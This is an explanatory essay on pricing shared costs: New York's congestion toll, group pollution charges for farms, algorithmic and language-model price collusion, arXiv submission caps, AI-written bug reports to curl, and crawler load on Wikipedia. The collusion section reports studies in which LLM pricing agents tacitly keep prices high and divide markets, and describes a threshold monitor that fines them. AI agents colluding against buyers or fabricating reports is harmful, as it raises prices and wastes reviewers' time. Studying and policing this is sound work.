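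Most of the benefit went to people who paid nothing. According to Jalopnik's *Manhattan's Congestion Pricing Also Slashed Drive Times In The Suburbs*, drivers going into the city saved about three minutes per trip and drivers on trips elsewhere saved only eight seconds, but there were at least 100 times as many trips elsewhere, so those drivers saved more time in total. The early version of the study found that speeds rose by similar amounts in rich and poor neighbourhoods.

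Supporters answer the fairness objection by saying that few poor New Yorkers drive to work in Manhattan. Before the toll began, the Community Service Society, an anti-poverty organisation, estimated that only about 2% of the working poor in the city's other boroughs would regularly have to pay it. This makes the toll less unfair on average, but it doesn't help a night-shift worker who lives far from a subway station.

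New York offers such drivers a discount. Under the MTA's *Low-Income Discount Plan*, people with an annual income of up to $50,000 pay half the peak toll after their first ten trips in a month. Someone who drives in only eight times in a month therefore gets no discount, while someone who drives in on 20 weekdays pays $135 instead of $180.

The MTA compensates people mainly by spending the toll revenue on public transport. Through October 2025 the toll brought in $573 million and cost $105 million to operate, a much smaller share of revenue than in London. Net revenue for the first year exceeded $550 million. It supports $15 billion of investment, including subway signals, lifts and new trains. This helps poorer residents more than a tax cut for drivers would, but many of the improvements will take years and may not be near the people who pay. In *Distributional welfare impacts and compensatory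 transit strategies under NYC congestion pricing*, Ren, Ji and Chow (2025) identify the groups and areas most affected and study how better transit could make up for their losses.

Taxi passengers pay $0.75 per trip, and Uber and Lyft passengers pay $1.50. The MTA set these amounts so that a vehicle's charges over an average day add up to about one car toll. Ostrovsky and Yang (2025) argue that this is unfair to people who drive themselves, and ineffective because private cars are a minority of the traffic in the zone. A taxi can circulate all day, while a private car may park after one trip. The 2026 counts fit their argument, since weekday entries by private cars, pickups and vans fell by 7% while those by taxis and ride-hailing cars rose by 2%. Every discount or exemption has a similar drawback, because a car that pays less takes up just as much road.

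The toll was politically fragile because it was so visible. Only 29% of New York residents supported it in December 2024, and the state's governor had already postponed it once. The Trump administration then tried to revoke federal approval for the toll, but a federal judge ruled this unlawful. *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC* (Nessen, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the same administration offered $100 million in grants for similar schemes and other traffic measures elsewhere.

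### A river and five farms

A toll works because a camera can count each car. Similarly, a regulator can meter the waste a factory discharges through a pipe. Farm pollution is harder to charge for because fertiliser seeps through the soil or washes off the fields when it rains, and mixes with fertiliser from other farms. The regulator can measure the pollution downstream but can't tell how much came from each farm.

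The economist Kathleen Segerson proposed a solution in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control* (1988). The regulator sets a pollution target for the whole river. If pollution exceeds the target, each farm pays for the entire excess, as though it alone had caused it. If pollution is below the target, each farm receives a payment calculated the same way. Segerson also considered adding a fixed penalty for missing the target.

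Suppose five farms each release six units a month, and each unit causes 10 in damage. A farm can cut its first unit at a cost of 4, its second for 8 and its third for 12. The first two cuts are worth making because each costs less than the damage it prevents, but the third costs more. If every farm makes two cuts, the total falls from 30 units to 20, so the regulator sets the target at 20 and charges each farm 10 for every unit the total is above the target.

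Suppose four farms make their cuts and the fifth does nothing. The total is 22, and each farm owes 20. The fifth farm saved 12 by not cutting, so it ends up 8 worse off than if it had cut. The charge therefore gives it the same incentive as a meter on its own land would. If all five farms make their cuts, the river meets the target and no farm owes a charge.

The scheme has a problem when one farm doesn't respond. Each unit above the target causes 10 in damage, but the regulator collects 50. The four farms that cut their pollution have already spent 12 each, and they owe as much as the neighbour who did nothing.

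### Why the farms can't just split the bill

Collecting only 10 for each excess unit and splitting it among the five farms seems fairer, but it gives no farm a reason to make a cut on its own. Each farm would pay 2 per excess unit, so a cut would save it only 2, and even the cheapest cut costs 4. The total would stay at 30, and each farm would owe 20. All five would have been better off making two cuts each, which would have cost each farm 12.

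Splitting the bill unequally doesn't solve the problem. For all five farms to make the right cuts, polluting one more unit has to cost each farm about 10. But that unit adds only 10 to the bill they share, so they can't each pay 10. If one farm pays the whole bill, it will make its cuts, but the other four will not.

The economist Bengt Holmström proved a general version of this in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), for groups that produce something together when nobody can observe each member's effort. If the members divide exactly what they produce, no way of dividing it gives all of them an incentive to work as hard as would be best for the group, because anyone who does a little less bears only part of the loss. His solution was an outsider who can take money away from the team when it falls short, so that the payments no longer have to add up to what the team produced.

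In Segerson's scheme the regulator is the outsider, so it has to give the money to someone other than the farms, such as the towns downstream. If it returned the 50 to the farms in equal shares, each would get back the 10 it had paid, and the incentive would disappear. New York doesn't have this problem, because one driver's $9 has almost no effect on the quality of her own subway station.

The economists Mukesh Eswaran and Ashok Kotwal pointed out in 1984 that the outsider, who collects money when the team fails, has a reason to want it to fail and could secretly pay one member to slack off. A regulator that receives 50 for every 10 of damage could likewise be tempted to set a target that the farms can't meet.

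### Group charges in the laboratory

Researchers have tested these schemes in experiments where participants, often students, play polluters for real money. Each participant privately chooses how much to pollute and earns more by polluting more. The experimenter then announces only the total and applies the charge.

John Spraggon (2002), in *Exogenous targeting instruments as a solution to group moral hazards*, used groups of six. With Segerson's combination of charges and payments, the groups came close to the target on average, but some participants cut too much and others too little. This wastes money even when the river is clean enough, because some expensive cuts replace cheap ones.

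A fixed fine for missing the target worked less well. In the farm example, if every farm is fined 30 when the group misses the target, a farm that expects the other four to make their cuts would spend 12 on its own to avoid the fine. But if it expects two of them to do nothing, its own cuts would be wasted, because the group would miss the target anyway. Either expectation can come true if the farms share it and act on it.

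Talking should help a group agree on the better outcome under a fixed fine, but it can lead the group to cut pollution too much when the regulator pays for beating the target. No farm acting alone would make the third cut, because it costs 12 and earns only 10. But if all five agree to make it, the river ends up five units below the target and each farm receives 50. The regulator pays out 250 for an environmental benefit worth 50, which cost the farms 60 to produce. Gregory Poe and colleagues (2004) found this kind of excessive cutting when they let participants talk, in *Exploring the Performance of Ambient-Based Policy Instruments When Nonpoint Source Polluters Can Cooperate*.

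Combining charges with payments may fail even if participants don't talk to one another. In *Efficiency of Nonpoint Source Pollution Instruments* (2005), François Cochard, Marc Willinger and Anastasios Xepapadeas tested a group whose members also suffered from one another's pollution. The combination left participants worse off than no regulation. A charge with no payment for beating the target was efficient and reliable, as was a tax on each participant's own polluting activity. The group fine was fairly efficient but less predictable.

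The right charge therefore depends on whether the polluters act separately or together. Five independent farms must each be charged 10. If they make decisions as one, a charge of 2 each is enough, because the group takes all five payments into account. If the regulator guesses wrong, the farms will cut pollution far too much or hardly at all. A charge on a group of AI agents would face the same uncertainty, since copies of one model might pursue a shared goal or might interfere with one another, as many of the agents in the July attack did.

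### Why governments rarely use them

Economists have known about Segerson's scheme for decades, but hardly any government has adopted it in full. The obvious reason is that it charges people for what their neighbours do. A farmer who has done everything the regulator asked can still receive a bill, and she can't defend herself by proving she was careful. The bills could also be very large. With 100 farms instead of five, the regulator would collect 1,000 for every 10 of damage above the target, and some farms might go bankrupt because of a failure elsewhere.

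The incentive also works only if farmers believe that their own cuts will affect the measurement. Heavy rain can wash more fertiliser into a river, and nitrate in groundwater may take years or decades to reach it, so a farm's bill this year could depend mostly on the weather and on what a previous owner did. Segerson allowed for random variation by basing the charge on expected damage, but a charge that is correct on average may still seem arbitrary to a farmer who has one bad year.

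Regulators usually have the simpler option of controlling something they can see. They can tax fertiliser, limit how much manure farmers spread, or pay farmers to leave a strip of grass beside the river. These measures are less precise, because the same bag of fertiliser does more harm on a steep field next to the water than on a flat one far away. But under them, each farmer is responsible only for her own conduct.

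Florida came closer to a group charge in 1994, with a law to protect the Everglades wetlands from phosphorus. It required farms in a large area south of Lake Okeechobee to cut the area's total phosphorus by 25% and imposed a tax on each acre of farmland. The tax was due to rise over time, but farmers could earn credits against the increase if the area as a whole beat the target. Phosphorus has since fallen by more than half on average, according to the state agency that manages the water. The drop can't be attributed to the credits alone, because the law also required each farm to adopt approved practices, such as pumping less water off its fields after rain. Florida also avoided the harshest feature of Segerson's scheme, since a farmer whose neighbours did badly could miss out on credits but never had to pay for all the damage they caused.

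## Pricing algorithms that keep prices high without an agreement

Farm pollution is hard to charge for because nobody can measure each farm's share. A shop's prices, by contrast, are easy to see, but high prices are legal. Economists call it tacit collusion when firms or algorithms keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to do so. Buyers may pay as much as they would to a secret cartel, but an investigator who read all the firms' emails would find no agreement.

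### How a high price holds

Suppose two shops on the same street sell the same phone charger. If both charge a high price, each earns $10 a day. If one undercuts the other, it earns $16 and the other earns $2. If both charge the low price, each earns $6. On any single day, a shop earns more with the low price, whatever the other charges.

But the shops compete every day. Suppose each one charges the high price until the other cuts, then charges the low price for two days and returns to the high price. A shop that undercuts gains $6 on the first day and loses $4 on each of the next two, so it ends up $2 behind. Neither shop therefore has a reason to cut, even if they never communicate.

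The punishment works only if it comes quickly. If one shop took three days to notice the other's price cut, the shop that cut its price would gain $18, and the punishment would have to last five days to cancel that gain. Software that checks competitors' prices every few minutes removes nearly all of the delay.

### Simulated sellers and German petrol stations

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed that software can learn such a strategy by itself. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of the profit it expects from each price in each situation. The program usually picks the price with the highest expected profit, sometimes tries a random one, and updates the table afterwards. Two of these programs competed, each choosing among 15 prices and remembering only the prices both charged in the previous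 round. They had no instructions to cooperate and no way to communicate.

The programs' profits usually reached between 70% and 90% on a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit. To find out why, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and both returned to the old price over several rounds. The first program nearly always lost more from this response than it had gained from its cut. High prices were harder to sustain with more sellers. In the main setup, profits on the same scale were 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

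The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, which would take over a thousand years if they set one price a day. A firm could train its software in a simulation first, but its real competitors might not behave like the simulated ones.

Abada and Lambin (2023) argued that some high prices in such experiments can result from programs that haven't explored enough, rather than from collusion. A program might try a low price while its competitor is charging an even lower one, and earn little. If it then stops experimenting, it may never learn that undercutting usually pays. The forced price cut helps to identify these cases, because a program that has only failed to explore doesn't retaliate. Another test is to remove the program's memory of past prices, which it needs in order to punish a competitor. In *Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or spurious?* (2023), Calvano and colleagues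 accepted that high prices sometimes appear even where collusion is impossible by design. Buyers overpay in both cases, but better software might fix poor learning, while it would probably make a punishment strategy more effective.

The best evidence from a real market is *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), in which Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations. They didn't know which stations used pricing software, so they looked for ones that abruptly began to change prices more often and respond to competitors faster around 2017, when such software became widely available. Among these stations, profit margins rose at those with a local competitor but not at those without one. Where two stations competed, margins stayed the same if only one adopted the software. If both did, margins rose by 28%, according to a 2020 version of the study, and the rise didn't begin until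 about a year later.

Tacit collusion would produce this pattern. If the software merely predicted demand better, a station with no competitor should have benefited too. The delay suggests that the programs, or the people supervising them, needed time to learn. But the researchers inferred which stations had the software and never saw how it worked, so they couldn't test whether it punished price cuts.

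### Language models as price setters

Pricing agents built on language models don't need long practice at setting prices, because the models' training already covers price wars. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that such agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. The wording of the instructions made a large difference. Agents charged less if their prompt mentioned that undercutting competitors usually sells more products, but they still charged more than competitive firms would. The paper's analysis of the agents' behaviour identified concern about price wars as one cause of the high prices.

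Agents can also avoid competing by dividing up the market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), two simulated firms each chose how much to make of two products. Each firm could make one product more cheaply than its rival. In all ten reported runs with this setup, each firm effectively took over the product it could make more cheaply and left the other to its rival, without communicating directly.

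These results make it hard to say who is at fault. A merchant who tells an agent to maximise long-run profit has given an ordinary instruction, and a harmless-looking phrase elsewhere in the prompt may determine how much customers pay. The developer trained the model for general use, not specifically to set prices. Neither agent can sustain the high price alone, because the price depends on how the other agent responds.

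### The missing agreement

Competition law mostly does not cover this kind of pricing unless there was an agreement. Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) explains that the main federal statute, the Sherman Act, and California's Cartwright Act both prohibit agreements that restrain trade. The two charger shops would have broken the law by agreeing on the high price, but not by each arriving at it alone. One practical reason for this rule is that a court could hardly order a shop to ignore its competitor's price.

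In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Agents* (2018), the economist Joseph Harrington suggested banning pricing algorithms that use collusive strategies, whether or not anyone agreed to anything. Such a ban could be enforced because investigators can run a program, show it a competitor's price cut and record its response, whereas a court can't observe whether a manager plans to punish a competitor. The test would have to distinguish punishment from ordinary competition, since an honest competitor also lowers its price after a rival's cut. Testing language models would be even harder, because their pricing can change with a phrase in the prompt.

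### RealPage and shared pricing software

Regulators have had more success where competitors use the same software. RealPage's software recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department alleged that the software used private information from competing landlords to set rents, and that some of its features limited rent cuts. It also alleged that RealPage hosted meetings where competing property managers shared sensitive information. Investigators in such a case can examine contracts, data transfers and meetings, none of which exist when two programs learn separately.

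On 24 November 2025 the department announced a proposed settlement. It included no fine or finding of wrongdoing, and it needed a court's approval (Baker McKenzie, 2025). RealPage would have to stop using competitors' private data when recommending rents, and any private data used to train its models would have to be at least 12 months old. A monitor would oversee the company for three years (Reuters, *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting*, 2025).

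Although the case began as a search for culprits, this remedy is close to a system-level rule change, because it would alter the software for every landlord who uses it, including any who never meant to coordinate. But it binds only RealPage. Landlords who switched from shared software to separate programs that read public rents could still end up with high prices in the way Calvano and colleagues described.

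Renters got their money through private lawsuits that began in late 2022 and named RealPage and about 50 large owners and operators, according to Strupp (2026) in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. A federal court has approved the settlements. The companies that settled deny wrongdoing, and the court has not decided who was right, according to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The fund of $359,925,000 covers rent paid over about seven years. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated in 2024 that pricing software had cost American renters $3.8 billion in 2023 alone. If that is roughly right, the payment is small compared with what the companies gained, though they also had to change how they do business.

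Other cases continue. One landlord agreed to pay $7 million in penalties, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*. The attorneys general of four other states and the District of Columbia may still seek fines and court orders but can't claim damages for their residents, as Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* explains. A trial in the District of Columbia that was due to begin in March 2027 no longer has a start date.

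New York tried a broader rule. In October 2025 it became the first state to ban landlords from setting rents with pricing algorithms, according to Multifamily Dive (2026), and the law took effect that December. RealPage sued, and on 29 September 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked the part that bars landlords from following recommendations from software with a "coordinating function". *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* (Devlin, 2026) explains that the judge treated the recommendations as commercial speech, which the US constitution partly protects, and called the decision a "close call". New York has asked her to reconsider, and RealPage opposes the request, according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*.

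California was more cautious. Its law AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, covers any pricing method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data. California Legislature's *AB 325* (2025) contains three main provisions:

- Nobody may use or distribute such a method as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade.
- Nobody may use or distribute it while coercing someone else into adopting the price it recommends.
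- A lawsuit can go ahead if the alleged facts make a conspiracy plausible.

The last provision may matter most. Suppose two landlords adopt the same software and both raise rents by 8% the following month. In federal court, renters who sue generally have to allege facts that exclude the possibility that each landlord acted independently (Morgan Lewis, 2025). California no longer requires this. Renters there still have to prove a conspiracy later, but their case can get far enough for them to demand the landlords' records.

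An early draft of AB 325 would have banned pricing algorithms that rely on competitors' private data, but legislators dropped the ban. Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith, in *AB 325 and SB 763*, describe the result as "same prohibited conduct, new lower pleading standard". That slightly understates the provision on coercion, which doesn't mention a conspiracy. But AB 325 doesn't cover the charger shops if each has its own program. Even if both used the same language model to watch each other's prices, a court would still need evidence of a conspiracy or coercion.

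### Steering buyers towards sellers that cut prices

An online marketplace can try to lower prices without proving a conspiracy, because it controls what buyers see. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) examines how it might do this. The simplest rule is to display only the cheapest offer. A seller that undercuts the others then wins almost every buyer, which makes undercutting much more tempting. In theory, this can lower prices even when sellers collude.

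The rule worked poorly against Q-learning programs, which learned to take turns offering the lower price. Suppose seller A lists a lamp at $20 and seller B lists it at $21 this week, and they swap prices next week. The marketplace always displays the cheaper lamp, so each seller gets all the buyers half the time, and buyers still pay close to what a monopolist would charge.

The rule that worked also took past prices into account. A seller that wins the display spot by cutting its price keeps it in later rounds unless it raises the price again or another seller undercuts it by a wide margin. If that margin is $2 and B cuts its price to $19 during A's week, A can regain the spot only by charging $17 or less. One cut now brings B more than a week of sales, and retaliation costs A more. With this rule, the programs could no longer rotate buyers between them, and prices fell.

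The drawback is that the marketplace treats sellers unequally. If A now offers the lamp at $18, the marketplace still shows buyers B's lamp at $19. Buyers who would have preferred a different lamp also have less choice. Johnson and colleagues found that lower prices could also benefit a marketplace, even one that takes a percentage of each sale.

Other researchers let the marketplace find its own rule by trial and error. In *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (2022), the marketplace commits to a display rule, the sellers' programs adapt to it, and the marketplace judges the rule by how well buyers end up doing. *Stackelberg POMDP* (2022) makes the problem more realistic by hiding the sellers' costs from the marketplace, so the marketplace can't just refuse to display anything above a fixed price. A $15 limit on lamps would be useful if they cost $12 to make, but would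 leave no lamps to display if they cost $16.

All of this evidence comes from simulations, mostly with two simple programs. It also applies only where an operator controls what buyers see, and no operator controls which petrol stations drivers see.

### Fines for two simulated firms

In January 2026, *Institutional AI*, part of a wider programme for governing markets of AI agents, tested penalties directly on language models. It repeated the setup with two firms and two products, a version of Cournot competition, in which firms choose quantities and the price falls as total output rises. Each firm saw up to 30 rounds of past prices, quantities, profits and market shares, and kept its own notes.

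In the original setup, the first firm can make product A for 40 a unit and product B for 50, while the second firm's costs are reversed. The price of each product starts at 100 and falls with output. In theory, if the firms compete, each will make both products, with about 64% of its output in the one that costs it less to make, and both products will sell for about 63. If each firm makes only its lower-cost product, the price rises to 70 and each firm's profit rises by about 25%.

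The researchers compared three regimes. In the first, the firms had no rules. In the second, their prompts contained a ban on collusion, market division and holding back output, and a warning that someone might be monitoring them. In the third, the firms were subject to published rules with automatic penalties.

A simple program with fixed thresholds, not a language model, looked for violations. It never read the agents' notes or reasoning, only the public market data, and it watched for four signs:

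- Both firms change their output sharply in the same direction in one round.
- The firms' outputs of a product stay unusually close for several rounds.
- One firm dominates a product. The program squares each firm's market share and adds the results, which gives 0.5 for an even split and 1 for a monopoly.
- A firm concentrates its output on one product.

The first violation brought a warning. Repeated violations led to fines of 35%, then 75%, then 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200. As a last resort, the program could suspend a firm, for example for five rounds. A firm that behaved well for two rounds could earn a credit towards a lower fine. Every round, each firm received a notice of its own status, the other firm's status and how to recover.

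The lowest fine, 35%, is large enough in principle to deter firms from dividing the market. Dividing it raises profit by about 25%, so it stops being worthwhile once a firm expects to be fined in more than about 56% of rounds. With a 100% fine, the threshold is 20% of rounds.

### What the fines achieved

The researchers scored each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe), according to how far the firms' specialisation and market shares exceeded the competitive prediction. With the costs above, a run would score 4 if one firm put more than about 84% of its output into one product. The researchers used three models, and the two agents in each run had either the same model or different ones. This gave six configurations, each run 15 times per regime, for a total of 90 runs per regime.

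| Models | No rules | Written prohibition | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |
| **Mean score, all runs** | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
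| **Runs with severe collusion** | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Penalties lowered the score in every configuration. The written prohibition didn't reliably help. It seems to have reduced collusion between two copies of Grok-4 Fast, but two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. Pairing different models didn't prevent collusion either, so a market with a variety of agents isn't necessarily safer.

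Both firms faced the same rules, but the penalties fell on individual firms. In one run, a GPT-5 Mini firm faced a penalty rate of 100% while its competitor was in good standing. The successful regime therefore changed the rules for the whole system and also identified culprits. The culprits were easy to find because each firm's output was public, so nobody had to search agents' logs for a decisive error. The rules also penalised the pattern itself, which avoided the law's main difficulty of finding evidence of an agreement. A real competition authority generally can't fine a firm just for specialising.

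The threat of penalties alone was not enough. Across the 90 runs, the program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and only nine runs passed without any action against a firm. The firms apparently changed their behaviour after being caught, often more than once.

It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from the fines. The notices told firms to "diversify across commodities", which is almost exactly what the score measures. An agent could have followed this advice even if the fines didn't influence it. The written prohibition also forbade specialisation, but it gave no feedback on how the firm was doing. A fourth regime with the notices but no fines would have helped separate the two effects.

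The main results also don't measure how much buyers gained. Total profits fell by about 16% compared with no rules, but fines account for part of that. Firms made to diversify also produce less efficiently, because each makes more of the product it is worse at. A firm that specialises because it is good at one thing could receive the same fine as one that is avoiding competition.

*Institutional AI* acknowledges other limits. Two firms are the easiest case to monitor, and the agents had no way to talk to each other. Firms might learn to stay just below fixed thresholds. The firms in the study also couldn't escape a fine by returning under a new name, as the spammers did. Suspension is a strange penalty in a market with two firms, because it gives the remaining firm a temporary monopoly. The program suspended firms 12 times and rejected another 244 requests for suspension because the firms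 had not coordinated for long enough.

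## Floods of AI-made submissions and automated requests

AI makes it much quicker to write a research paper, but somebody still has to check it. When many people use AI to write papers or look for software bugs, much of the extra work falls on reviewers, who are often volunteers. Web crawlers, programs that copy web pages in bulk, also strain the servers that deliver those pages. The overload can happen without anybody breaking a rule, just as prices can end up high without anyone agreeing to raise them.

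### Two papers a month

arXiv is a website where researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and other fields post papers, often before a journal has reviewed them. Volunteer moderators check each submission. On 1 October 2026 arXiv introduced a rate limit of two submissions per person per calendar month.

*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls the cap a "stopgap" that gives arXiv time to improve its moderation and decide what to expect of authors who use AI. People used to be able to write papers only so fast, and moderators restrained the few who submitted far more. With AI, nobody is sure what the limit is. arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets, about one for every four or five papers.

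Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small proportion of authors send many poor papers and take up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time. Good papers can then wait for days or weeks. Moderators could already single out individual authors and limit them at their discretion. But many of the unwanted papers are only thin, or report one study in several slices, so a moderator who restricts their author has to make and defend a judgement about quality, which a fixed limit on submissions per author avoids.

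### Why submissions kept rising

In October arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). arXiv's cap limits how many papers each person can submit, but not how many people submit. Suppose 90 people submit one paper each and ten submit five each, for a total of 140. A cap of two papers per person would cut the total to 110. If 30 newcomers then submitted one paper each, the total would return to 140.

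Co-authors can also get round the limit by taking turns to submit, because a paper counts only against the person who submits it, according to a summary of the rules by theHigherGeometer (2026). The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to do this. arXiv could prevent it by counting each paper against every author, but then a student's paper might have to wait because her supervisor's name was already on two others that month.

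One month of data is weak evidence of whether the cap works. Submissions had doubled in two years, growing by an average of about 2.8% a month. At that rate, October would have had about 41,500 submissions, slightly fewer than it did. But October is a day longer than September, and daily submissions rose by only 1%. Submissions may also vary with the academic calendar, and nobody knows how many there would have been without the cap.

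The total number of submissions is also a poor measure of what arXiv wanted. If prolific authors sent 1,000 fewer bad papers and newcomers sent 1,000 more good ones, the total would stay the same, but the moderators' work would get easier. The waiting time for good papers and the number of rejections would be better measures.

### The cost to prolific authors

Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap lets the moderators' available time determine how much science gets published. With AI tools and automated experiments, a researcher may now get from a question to a result in days. Someone who finishes four papers in October can post two and keep the other two until November, but someone who finishes four every month will have 24 papers waiting after a year.

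Rejected papers count towards the cap, so an honest author can lose half of that month's allowance if a moderator rejects a paper by mistake. This hurts people who work alone most, because they have no co-author to submit for them.

### Bans for careless authors

arXiv also acts against individuals. In May 2026 it announced that it would ban authors for a year if they submitted careless AI-written work. According to AlternativeTo, authors are responsible for errors such as invented references and leftover comments from a language model. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, said the penalties were largely meant to stop newcomers and bad actors from trying again and again, as Economist Writing Every Day reports.

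An invented reference is good evidence because a moderator can look it up and find that it doesn't exist. But a thin paper with real references offers no such evidence, and authors can use software to check their references before they submit. The ban therefore catches careless authors more than those who submit too many papers. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity, welcomed the policy but doubted that it could work on this scale. *Ban for Authors Submitting AI Content 'Welcome but Unenforceable'* cites a study that found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted on four preprint servers in 2025.

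arXiv had already made it harder for a banned author to return under another name. Until January 2026 an academic email address was enough for a new author. Now newcomers need an endorsement from an established one, which works much like the dues that Friedman and Resnick describe and is hardest on those who don't know anyone in the field.

arXiv has shifted some of the checking to others too. Since October 2025 its computer science section has accepted review articles and position papers only after peer review at a journal or conference, as *Attention Authors* (2025) explains.

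### Invented flaws in curl

The curl project has tried a similar range of measures against AI-written reports of security flaws. curl is a free program for transferring data, installed perhaps 30 billion times in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. The project used to pay people who found security flaws, from $500 for a minor one to $10,000 for a critical one. Then people began asking AI models to find flaws and sending in whatever the models produced.

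*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) covers a talk by Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, about the effect of AI-made security reports on the project. One detailed report from May 2025 claimed a flaw in a function that doesn't exist in curl and included a faked debugging session. About one report in six used to identify a real security flaw, but by early 2026 only one in 20 or 30 did. At a rate of one in 25, a report still earned its sender $20 on average, even if each valid report received only the minimum payment. Sending a bad report took almost no effort but could waste hours of the curl team's time.

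Stenberg first targeted the people sending the reports. He added a question to the form about whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned reporters, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked a little better, but not well enough. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports, which changed the incentive for everyone.

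A month later the flow of reports had "dried out substantially", according to *curl security moves again* (2026). But curl had also moved its reporting from the platform HackerOne to GitHub, so some senders may not have known where to send reports. On 1 March curl returned to HackerOne, still without payments, and the reports came back. By late May it was getting more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024, according to Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026).

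These reports were much better. The share that identified a real security flaw returned to about 15% or 16%, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of one of Stenberg's posts. In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring, although every recent report had involved AI. Ending the payments removed one reason to send junk, but dozens of other projects saw the same improvement, so better AI tools probably explain most of it.

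Curl could have charged for reports instead. A reader commenting on Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 per report and paying $20 if the flaw was real. Senders would break even if half their reports were right. Someone who was right once in 25 times would lose $9.20 per report on average, which would discourage most junk. But at the 15% success rate of the better reports, senders would still lose $7 per report. Many of those reports would have pointed out ordinary bugs worth fixing, so the fee would also have kept out useful reports.

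### Too many accurate reports

When most reports are accurate, a project has few submitters to ban. Stenberg argues that curl can't ignore real flaws just because somebody used AI to find them, since that would leave its users vulnerable. In *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, he writes that the project had confirmed 81 security flaws in 2026 by mid-November.

Each report takes hours or days to assess. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour per finding, reviewing them would have cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. The person who runs the scan doesn't have to pay for the review, so its cost is an externality.

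In October, while receiving about ten new reports a day, curl changed its rules again. From 26 October it asked people to post reports of low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. It keeps only the more serious ones private. Over 90% of reports in recent years had turned out to be below high severity. The change relieves curl's maintainers, but Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, admits that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit these flaws before users receive a fix.

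Curl also limited each contributor to two open pull requests, or proposed code changes, at a time. Like arXiv's cap, this limit applies whether or not the contributor uses AI, as Stenberg explained in his weekly email *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. But because it limits unfinished work rather than work per month, it restricts honest, productive people less than a monthly cap would. Someone whose changes are good enough to be accepted quickly can submit another straight away, while someone who sends a poor change has to fix or withdraw it first.

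In *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026*, Stenberg wrote that only eight security reports had arrived that week, none of them confirmed. One quiet week doesn't show that the new policy reduced the flood, but the policy seems to have brought in extra help, which neither the bans nor the end of payments could do. The public reports were giving newcomers something to work on, and more than 200 people had contributed code during the year, a record. Stenberg was also spending more of his own time reviewing the newcomers' work.

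Even when curl knows who sent a large batch of reports, removing the sender may not help much. In early November, after curl joined Anthropic's free scanning programme, the company sent it 45 supposed security flaws at once. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, says his team confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and following the advice in the last report would have created the flaw it described. Stenberg may leave the programme if the findings remain this trivial, but he thinks other people with similar tools would probably have reported the same problems if curl hadn't joined.

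### Crawlers at Wikipedia

Crawlers collect text and images to train AI models or answer users' questions. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said in April 2025 that the bandwidth used to download its images, videos and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024. Automated programs accounted for about 35% of page views but 65% of the foundation's most expensive traffic.

The difference comes from how Wikimedia stores its pages. It keeps copies of popular pages in data centres close to readers, so delivering them takes few resources. Requests for obscure pages more often go to its main data centres, which uses more resources. People tend to read the same popular articles, while a crawler works through everything. If the two percentages are comparable, a crawler's request was more than three times as likely as a human reader's to be resource-intensive.

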